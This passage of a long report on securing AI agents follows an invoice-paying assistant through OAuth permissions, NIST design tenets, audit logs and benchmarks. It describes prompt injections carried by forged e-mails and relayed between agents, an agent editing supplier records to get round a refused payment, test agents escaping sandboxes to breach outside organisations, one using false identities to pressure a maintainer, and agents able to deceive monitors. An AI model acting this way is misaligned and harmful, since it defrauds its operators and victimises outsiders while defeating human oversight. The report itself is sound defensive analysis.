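3. The payment service checks who is calling. It is the assistant.
4. The payment service checks whether the assistant may pay €4,312. It may.
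5. The money goes to the thief.

Both checks worked correctly, but neither applied to the thief, who has no rights at the company and never contacted the payment service. The loss could also exceed one invoice, since forty calls for €4,900 each would pass the same checks and cost €196,000.

Now suppose the assistant has no standing right to pay anyone.

1. Weber makes the same request. Before the model opens any e-mail, ordinary code looks up the open Hartmann invoice in the company's records.
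2. The code obtains a permission for one payment of up to €4,312 to the Hartmann account on file, valid for ten minutes.
3. The model reads the thief's e-mail and returns the same fraudulent call as before.
4. The payment service compares the call with the permission, finds a different account number and refuses.

The e-mail misled the model just as much, but it can now cause at most a payment that the company owes Hartmann anyway. This protection depends on where the permission's details come from. If the code took the account number from the e-mail, or if the thief had already got his own number into the supplier records, the payment service would approve the payment to him.

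The narrow permission also requires a predictable task, as CaMeL's programs do. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For open-ended tasks, a company could give the assistant read-only permission at first and make it request a new, narrow permission for each payment. The company would then need a reliable way to decide on those requests.

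### How OAuth 2.0 delegates access

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to let a program act for a person without giving it the person's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in 2012. The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. For the invoice assistant, a common version works as follows:

1. The assistant's software sends Weber's browser to an *authorisation server*, the company's login service, with a request for a *scope*, a named category of access such as "payments".
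2. Weber logs in there, so the assistant never sees her password. A screen asks whether the assistant may start payments for her.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
4. The assistant's software exchanges this code for an *access token*, a string that the payment service will accept until it expires.
5. The scaffolding attaches the token to every payment call. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, still valid and covers payments.

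The token is far better than a shared password. It can be short-lived, cover payments but not Weber's personnel file, and identify both her and the assistant. The company can also revoke the assistant's access without changing her password.

But the scope contains no *purpose*. Weber agreed to payments because she wanted to pay Hartmann, and her token would work equally well for paying the thief. An IETF extension from 2023, Rich Authorization Requests, narrows this gap by replacing the one-word scope with structured details. A bank payment is one of the examples in the specification. In simplified form, the permission for Hartmann would be:

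```
type:      payment
payee:     Hartmann
account:   [the account on file]
amount:    4,312.00 EUR
```

These details limit what the assistant can do but don't record the purpose of Weber's request. If she has since disputed the invoice, the payment still matches the permission but defeats that purpose. The payment service must also support the format, and many services offer only broad scopes.

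Basic OAuth also covers only a person, a program and a service, with no way to express further delegation. If the assistant hands part of the job to a second agent, the simplest method is to pass on the token, which gives the second agent the same access as the first and makes the two indistinguishable in the log.

The server fixes a token's scope when it issues the token, but an agent may change its plan afterwards. An assistant that set out to pay one invoice might decide, after reading a reminder, to pay all the overdue ones. A broad scope would allow this, while a narrow one would block the extra payments until the assistant obtained another token, which is safer but slower. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorisation can adapt when an agent gains new tools, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. However, an agent's statement of intent is weak evidence if its model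 has just read a malicious e-mail that could have manipulated it.

Other extensions address narrower problems. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a secret key, so someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key. It does not stop a confused deputy from misusing a token, because the deputy holds the key and sends the call itself. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body for digital identity, developed AuthZEN, which gives services a common way to check each request with a separate policy program. The payment service could then check current facts, such as whether Weber has disputed the invoice, instead of relying on what was true when the server issued the token.

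The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". A company can therefore find that its bank or accounting software does not support a specification for limited payments, even if the specification itself is convincing.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses between February and April 2026, and these helped shape ten design tenets. They appeared on 27 October in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), by three NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE. As Biometric Update summarises them, the ten tenets together require the following, to which the table adds the invoice assistant's case:

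| What the tenets require | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Every agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The assistant never uses Weber's login |
| Each agent is traceable to whoever launched it | The log links the payment to Weber's request |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | One payment to Hartmann, within ten minutes |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The model proposes a payment, and a policy outside the model allows or refuses it |
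| People become involved when the stakes rise | A new bank account needs a person's approval |
| A tamper-evident trail records the agent's actions, and the agent cannot alter it | The payment service writes its own log |

Separating permission from decision is probably the most useful of these against prompt injection, because if the model could influence its own permissions, a persuasive e-mail could widen them. Biometric Update reports that NIST considers "guardrails alone" insufficient, and that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, in which the same request always gets the same answer. If a company gave the assistant its own identity but left it free to pay anyone, the log of a theft would be more informative, but the theft would not be prevented.

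NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. A buyer should therefore be sceptical of a vendor that claims to comply with all ten, and should ask how its product meets each one. The tenets are voluntary and have no conformity assessment, and NIST expects organisations to apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, environment and tools.

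Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which reviews answers to NIST's separate request for information on agent security, also found a consensus that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the firms it cites, such as Okta, sell identity products, so they gain if companies conclude that every agent needs an identity. The log entries for Weber's payment show that their technical argument is still sound.

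The project comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. It plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with architectures and build details. FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined one demonstration, for agents in software development. That will only partly help an accounts department, because a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover, whereas a faulty program can usually be restored from an earlier version. The centre is still inviting comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

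The concept paper's initial effort also concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. If Hartmann starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions about them, the company's assistant will be dealing with such an external agent.

### Security agencies, the IETF and OpenID

The joint guidance from security agencies in the Five Eyes countries is for organisations that deploy agents. NIST's tenets cover the design of identity systems, and the IETF and OpenID specifications define the messages those systems exchange. These documents therefore overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

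CISA (2026) named privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the new risks when it announced the guidance. In its edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies' reasons, as reported by TechInformed, are that an agent with too many privileges can magnify a single compromise and that opaque agent systems are harder to audit. The guidance also includes a confused-deputy scenario, in which a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many.

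| Question | Security agencies | NIST's tenets | IETF and OpenID work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much may the agent do? | Never broad or unrestricted access | Minimal, temporary, revocable access | Rich Authorization Requests can specify payee and amount |
| Who acted? | Treat accountability as one of five risk categories | A distinct identity for every agent | WIMSE, an emerging IETF standard for identifying programs across systems |
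| What if agents delegate? | Warn that some agents create sub-agents | Traceability to whoever launched the agent | Transaction Tokens, meant to carry authorisation along a chain |
| When must a person approve? | Before high-impact actions | When the stakes rise | No standard that settles the question |

The agencies' advice is currently the easiest to follow, since a company can withdraw the assistant's payment rights immediately. But "never broad" doesn't specify how narrow a permission should be. A vendor could argue that a limit of €5,000 per payment is narrow, even though forty payments would empty the account. The structured permission for Hartmann specifies exactly what is allowed, and a tester can check it by submitting a call with a different account number.

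### Several agents in a chain

Suppose the company replaces its single assistant with three agents. A mail agent reads the inbox, an invoice agent matches messages with records, and a payment agent starts payments. A fourth program, the *orchestrator*, uses a language model to decide which agent works next. This looks safer because the agent that reads outsiders' e-mails has no payment tool.

If the agents pass free text to each other, however, an instruction can travel where the thief cannot:

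1. The thief sends an e-mail that looks like an automatic error notice. It reports that Hartmann's bank returned the last payment and that the company must resubmit it to another account.
2. The mail agent summarises the message accurately and includes the new account number.
3. The orchestrator receives the summary from an internal agent. It takes resubmission as the next step and calls the payment agent.
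4. The payment agent receives an ordinary-looking order from the orchestrator and carries it out.

The mail agent only reported what it had read. By the last step, the text carries no sign that an outsider wrote it. A label saying "from an untrusted e-mail" might help if every agent preserved it, but Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text largely by its style. Each summary rewrites the thief's words in the company's style.

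Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They planted hostile content in places such as web pages and files that agents in several published multi-agent frameworks would read, aiming to make the system run the attacker's program on the user's machine. With GPT-4o, web-based attacks succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded every time. They worked even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection or refused to perform harmful actions, so testing each agent separately would have been misleading.

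GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also measured how often agents ran code, not how often they made fraudulent payments, so its percentages don't transfer to an accounts department. The more durable finding is that splitting a job among agents does not by itself create a trust boundary. The company could create one, as it could with a single assistant, by allowing only an invoice number and an amount through from the e-mails.

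Agents can also pass authority along the chain. If the orchestrator gives its own token to every agent, even the mail agent has payment rights. Each agent should receive permissions no broader than its part of the task. Token Exchange, an IETF extension from 2020, supports this. An agent sends its token to the authorisation server and receives another, which may have narrower permissions. The new token can name Weber as the person represented and the agent as the current actor, and can also list earlier actors.

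The specification treats the earlier actors in that list as information only and forbids services to base access decisions on them. The payment service could record that a request had passed through the mail agent, but under this rule it could not refuse the request for that reason. This is a limitation because the payment service should be more careful with requests that have been exposed to outside e-mail.

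Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the authorisation context along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks at each step. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* calls delegation over several hops the unresolved hard problem. It relies on a vendor's blog post, which is weak support for such a broad claim, but NIST also describes this work as still developing and has not yet published even a draft of its planned overlay for multi-agent systems.

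A narrow permission at the end of the chain helps even without these standards. If Weber's request produced a permission for one payment to the account on file for Hartmann, the payment service will reject the thief's account number, no matter how many agents have repeated it.

### An audit trail the agent cannot edit

A useful log entry for reconstructing a payment made through a chain of agents would include Weber's request, the permission and its limits, each agent that handled the task, the sources each one read, the exact payment call and the service's decision. Booth and colleagues want the project to track where prompts and input data came from, so that a policy can take this into account before an agent acts. An investigator could use the same records afterwards.

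They also ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". An established technique makes changes visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so altering the record of an old payment breaks its link to every later entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

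This technique cannot prove that the log is complete. If the agent's software writes the only log, it can omit a payment from the start. The payment service should therefore keep its own record, so that the company can compare the two and immediately investigate any payment that appears only in the service's record.

The log should include the agent's explanation, but an investigator should not treat it as fact. For example, an agent that records "Paid to the new account as instructed by the supplier" may be accurately summarizing a forged e-mail.

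### How much can human approval do?

Asking a person to approve each payment stops an injected call if the person notices the wrong account number, and it leaves a record of who accepted responsibility. But NIST warns that relying too heavily on approval causes "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

People sometimes approve login requests they did not start. In September 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. By Uber's account, the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker got in. An employee who has just given an agent a task has more reason to expect requests than the contractor had, and so perhaps less reason to read them.

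Evidence from agents is more limited. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests they approve, which would be more informative.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This may suit programming, where a developer can undo a bad edit, but an employee cannot stop a payment that has already gone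 out.

The number of approval requests affects how carefully staff can check each one. Suppose the accounts department pays 40 invoices a day and the assistant asks for approval five times per invoice. At 20 seconds each, these 200 requests take over an hour, and almost all are routine. If ordinary code instead lets through payments that match an order and an account on file, the staff might see only two or three requests a day, for new accounts and unusual amounts, and would have time to telephone the supplier about each one.

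NIST mentions another way to reduce interruptions, in which the user approves a "flight plan" once and the agent carries it out. Weber could approve a list of ten suppliers with their accounts and amounts. For this to work, software outside the model must enforce the list and require new approval if the agent departs from it. A plan described only in words, such as "pay this week's invoices", would give the agent broad authority again.

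The approval screen must also show what the payment call will do. If the model writes the summary, an injected instruction can make the screen show "Pay Hartmann €4,312" while the call contains the thief's account. Ordinary code should build the screen from the call and show the account on file beside the requested one. European payment rules already apply a similar idea to many online payments. The customer sees the payee and the amount, and the authentication code is valid only for that combination. The assistant's software could likewise tie Weber's approval to the payment call, so that any later change to the account or amount cancels it.

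The Model Context Protocol has a feature called *elicitation*, which lets an agent ask the user for more input during a task. This can prevent mistakes, for example when the agent asks Weber which of two Hartmann invoices she means. But the agent can also ask for her password, and if she supplies it, the agent can impersonate her again. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. The company should also configure its login service so that the assistant never needs staff passwords, and tell its staff this.

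## Harmful actions that no attacker asked for

An assistant can do damage with the permissions it has, even if it never sees a password or a malicious e-mail. If the accounts manager tells it to bring the number of overdue invoices to zero, it might pay a disputed one, such as an invoice for a Hartmann delivery that arrived broken. If it can edit the invoice records, it could also reach zero by moving every due date to next year.

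NIST named this kind of harm in its January request for information, and the Five Eyes security agencies include it among the "behaviour risks" in their guidance. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes their example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots.

The usual safeguards would not react to this. The agent has logged in under its own identity, and its job may well include changing update settings. An injection filter finds nothing because nobody has injected anything, and the monitoring software shows higher availability than before. The harm comes when an intruder exploits a flaw that a skipped update would have fixed, which may be months later. The investigators will start by looking for the intruder.

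### Why security standards expect a target

Most definitions treat a security incident as something that puts a system at risk. Under US federal law, an incident is an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates a law or a security policy. CISA applied the same idea to AI in a 2024 exercise. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them.

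*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists several roles that AI can play in an incident. Of these, only "victim or target" meets the working definition NIST shares with CISA.

If an agent breaks into another company's network, the break-in is an incident under these definitions, but it is the other company's incident. The agent's operator has lost no data and had no outage, so it may never start its own incident plan, even though it holds the agent's logs and can switch the agent off. For the uptime agent, it is debatable whether there is any incident on the day the updates stop, and the answer depends largely on whether the company has a written policy requiring them.

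In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a scheme from its 2021 white paper that already counted accidents such as unauthorised decisions and user errors as AI incidents, together with backdoors and data poisoning. Leaving accidents out is more serious with agents because they choose their own actions. *Agent Security RFI*, one of the responses to NIST's request, explains that an organisation now has to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution.

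### When test agents reached outsiders

The best evidence comes from AI developers' own tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the likely total at over 80, but that is a personal tally.

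The best-known victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and that the campaign touched four accounts at four outside services. Hugging Face said it found no changes to its models, datasets or public spaces, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*.

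Just Security points out that OpenAI had put the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from other systems, and never intended them to attack anyone. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, says OpenAI researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. If they are right, a better sandbox would contain the behaviour without removing its cause.

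On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. SC Media reports that two of the organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that computers outside the test then installed.

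Anthropic mainly blamed the test software and operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the test machines had a live internet connection, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. OpenAI reported a similar case from a test with the evaluation company Irregular, which later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one test scenario. A count of incidents can therefore overstate the number of separate failures.

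The Australian case involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance, which the government agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Delays of this length were common:

| Developer and event | Who was affected | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source a week after the attack ended |
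| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Services Australia | 84 days until notification |
| Anthropic, false tip to the police on 18 July | Philadelphia police | 72 days until anyone detected it |
| Google, May | Three companies | About four months until Google confirmed the breach |

The last three delays come from TechRadar, which adds that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy would have six days left to save its evidence after an 84-day delay, and none after a four-month delay.

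An agent can harm outsiders without escaping. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave several models a hacking challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet, with some safeguards off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

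Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that rate is a poor guide to how an agent in an accounts department would behave, because these agents had hacking tasks and the tests aimed to find out the most they could do. The delays are more relevant to ordinary companies, because a victim may see only strange activity on its own systems while the developer has the records that explain it.

### Ten practices in five phases

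On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which deals with incidents of this kind. The National Law Review describes its ten practices in detail.

| Phase | Practice | Example of what it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access and send their network traffic through a monitored gateway |
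| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Hold drills and score incidents by severity |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits, and watch the model, its scaffolding, the computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Test whether an agent could deceive or disable them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including actions that the controls rejected |
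| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, and voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses |
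| Report | 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Much of this is ordinary incident response, and the practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). But some of it is specific to agents, such as the recommendation that developers should design controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An ordinary accounting program usually leaves a badly configured permission unused, but an agent may come across it while looking for a way to finish its task.

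The agencies also distrust the monitors, because a monitor is often a second language model that reads what the agent writes, and the agent's text could manipulate it just as an e-mail can manipulate the invoice assistant. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* mentions a partial remedy from the document, using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, that check one another.

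For incidents that happen during a model's training, the recovery phase includes a warning against any repair that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. For example, if training penalises a model only when a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and continue the behaviour.

Operators should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST calls the practices document voluntary, and it is explicitly not legal or compliance guidance. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect it to become a benchmark for reasonable care, and its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That is plausible because few competing definitions exist, but no court has tested it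 yet.

### What counts as a control incident

The document defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the new federal term for AI) as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this, although a control incident was about to happen or could reasonably have been expected.

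The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so paying the disputed Hartmann invoice could qualify. The manager never told the assistant to leave disputed invoices alone, but implicit policies count, and any clerk would know to do so. If the payment service had refused the call, the event would probably be a near-miss. An operator could reply that the manager asked for every overdue invoice to disappear. The answer depends on the company's implicit policies, and people may disagree about what those are.

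The Five Eyes example fits the definition of a control incident less well. Nobody told the uptime agent to disable security updates, and doing so is significant. But updates are meant to keep intruders out, not to define the agent's task or help people oversee it. On a strict reading, this is a control incident only if the company had at least an implicit rule that the agent should leave updates alone.

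OpenAI's case with Irregular is hard to classify for a different reason. The test gave the model a fictional target whose name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked the real one. SC Media describes the model as believing it was still inside the exercise. The attack could be called instructed, since the model had been set to attack a target of that name. Another reading is that the operator limited the task to the exercise and the model went outside it. This second reading suits the document's purpose better, because the document's examples include agents exploiting a weakness that human error introduced.

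### An attack that the agent takes further

Actions that a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model produces count as instructed, so they are not control incidents. Separating them makes sense because the two need different investigations. If a thief's e-mail caused a payment, the company needs to look for the thief and close the route by which the e-mail reached the payment tool. If no outsider was involved, it needs to examine the task, the model and the permissions. The general guidance on cybersecurity incidents still applies to injected actions.

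The line is harder to draw when an agent does more than the attacker told it to. Consider this case:

1. A thief's e-mail asks the assistant to send Hartmann's payment to a new account.
2. The assistant tries, and the payment service refuses because the permission covers only the account on file.
3. The assistant has a second tool for correcting suppliers' addresses, and this tool can also edit bank details. The assistant uses it to change the account on file. Nothing in the e-mail mentioned supplier records.
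4. The assistant requests a new permission, and the payment goes through.

The thief instructed the assistant to make the payment it attempted in step 2. The change to the supplier records in step 3 can be read in two ways. It would not have happened without the e-mail, so one reading is that the injection caused it and the whole sequence falls outside the definition. The other is that the change was uninstructed, because the thief asked only for a payment and the assistant found its own way around a control. If the uptime agent's action is uninstructed despite serving the operator's goal, the change to the supplier records, which served the thief's goal, should be too.

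The second reading is more useful because it leads the company to repair both faults. A better mail filter might have stopped this e-mail, but the assistant could respond to the next refused payment in the same way, with no thief involved. An incident report that said only "prompt injection" would leave out the assistant's own fault. The company should therefore classify each action separately and allow one event to be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. The document recognises that the two can overlap, for instance when a rogue agent compromises another organisation's system.

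Whether a harmful action counts as instructed can depend on the sender's intentions. Suppose instead that Hartmann's own bookkeeper had sent the e-mail, writing "please settle all open items this week", and the assistant paid the disputed invoice as well. Hartmann is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the payment was uninstructed and may be a control incident. If a fraudster had sent the same sentence to obtain the same payment, the payment would be instructed, even though the company's logs could be nearly identical.

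According to Lebanon24's summary, an article that the identity security company BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer argues that the distinction is hard to apply because the cause of an agent's action is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. BeyondTrust benefits if companies focus on identities, but the argument holds for the invoice assistant. Whatever the cause, the company's first steps are to stop the assistant, withdraw its permissions and call the bank, and it can decide later which kind of incident it was.

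### Affected outsiders and the identity layer

TechRadar mainly objects that the document was written for the developers. None of the organisations on its list of victims was training or evaluating an agent when the harm occurred, so none belongs to the document's main audience. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes that audience as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly "high-risk, non-public systems" and agents with reduced safeguards before release.

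The document mentions outsiders mainly as people to notify. Under practice 8, a developer should tell them about the compromise and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. Those records would have been useful to Hugging Face in July. The National Law Review's account of practice 8 mentions no deadline, and because the practice is voluntary, a victim has no right to complain if notice arrives after 84 days. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but the bill isn't law.

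Companies can prepare for this without waiting for Congress. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests that a company check whether its incident plan covers a breach of its systems by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers. A company that has a contract with the developer can also write a notification deadline into it. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms don't help victims that have no contract with the developer, who may include anyone who happened to install the malicious package.

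The second objection is that the document leaves out identity. It lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. TechRadar points out that the list omits access tokens, service accounts and OAuth permissions, although a deployed agent acts through them. Identity providers and payment services also keep records that the agent did not write, and these can serve as evidence.

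This is partly unfair, because the document covers credentials elsewhere. It recommends least privilege and tells developers to revoke credentials that an agent accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document also refers to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. The BeyondTrust article calls identity the strongest part of the guide, though the guide rarely uses the word. The remaining gap is in detection, and it matters most to customers. If a vendor hosts the invoice assistant, the customer cannot watch the model or its host, only what the assistant's identity does in the customer's own mailbox, records and payment service.

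Revocation has a similar limit. TechRadar quotes the document's instruction that a developer revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent created a new access permission in a victim's system, the victim has to find and remove it.

The document's only answer to both objections is the remark that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. Some of these practices would suit the company with the invoice assistant well. It could adopt the document's idea of canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits, by adding an invented supplier that nobody has reason to pay. Any attempt to pay that supplier would set off an alarm. The company could also log payment calls that the service refused, since these may be the first sign of trouble.

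The company cannot carry out other practices on its own. It cannot preserve the weights of a model it only rents, and it cannot know whether the same model is misbehaving for another customer. It needs the vendor for both, and the vendor may need the model's developer. The remark on deployers does not divide these duties among the three.

### What other standards say about this case

The Five Eyes guidance covers deployers best. It tells organisations already using agents to assume that the agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For the invoice assistant, reversibility could mean holding each payment for a few hours so that somebody can cancel the one to Hartmann. The guidance is less useful once something has gone wrong, because it does not define a control incident or set out ten steps for handling one.

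ETSI requires AI systems to withstand "AI system failure", but this does not clearly cover the uptime agent, which met the measure set in its instructions and so did not fail in the ordinary sense. Operators who analysed their logs, as ETSI recommends, might notice the disabled updates. ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can list uninstructed actions among its AI risks, and then decides for itself what to do about them.

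The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. It defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and includes malfunctions that no attacker caused. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents. A wrong payment of €4,312 would be unlikely to meet the threshold. The reports go to the authorities, so Hugging Face would not have learned anything through the reporting duty alone.

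Japan's AI Safety Institute finds that existing incident frameworks, including NIST's, do not adequately deal with "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" or with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary. Its framework therefore assesses whether people can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it. For example, if an accounts department can withdraw an assistant's payment rights without shutting it down, staff can still use it to look up invoices during an investigation.

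NIST may close part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its general incident guidance, SP 800-61, and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The October practices mention deployed systems only in passing, but Part B could apply to them, including the invoice assistant. Until NIST decides, the company can write a simpler definition into its own incident plan: any payment or change to a supplier record that no authorised employee requested, whatever caused it.

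## How agent security is tested and certified

A company buying the invoice assistant will want to know how often an attacker could trick it. Vendors tend to answer with a percentage or a certificate. The percentage comes from a test in which somebody plants attacks and counts how many succeed. A vendor can earn some certificates without anyone attacking its system.

### What a test consists of

Most published defences against prompt injection report a score on AgentDojo, according to *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a tool for automated attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues gave it four simulated workplaces: an office with e-mail and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. One of the banking cases is close to the invoice assistant's job:

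1. The test software sets up a bank account with invented transactions and files, and gives the agent 11 tools.
2. The user asks the agent to pay a bill that is in a text file.
3. The software plants an attack in text that an outsider could plausibly control. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to his account.
4. The agent works on the user's request and chooses its own tool calls.
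5. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, the other whether it sent the attacker money.

The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker's goals, and the software combines each with each, which makes 144 cases. Ordinary code does the scoring because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. AgentDojo reports three figures:

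- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task correctly, without side effects from the attack.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves his goal.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the other two figures. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero under its default system prompt, partly because it often put off payments when the user had left details open. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. A company whose staff find the assistant too hesitant may make the same change, and the original score would then no longer apply.

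Similarly, weak models can look safe because they obey an injection but fail to carry it out. AgentDojo partly checks for this by also giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can achieve it (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

The first version of AgentDojo, from 2024, had 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and all the additional ones are in the office suite. NIST also maintains an extended copy, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which works with the British government's test software. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

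A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring everything it reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks are fully specified. "Pay the Hartmann invoice" would not count as fully specified, because the amount is in the invoice. CaMeL, which fixes an agent's steps before it reads any e-mail, had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks.

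### How new attacks turned 11 per cent into 81

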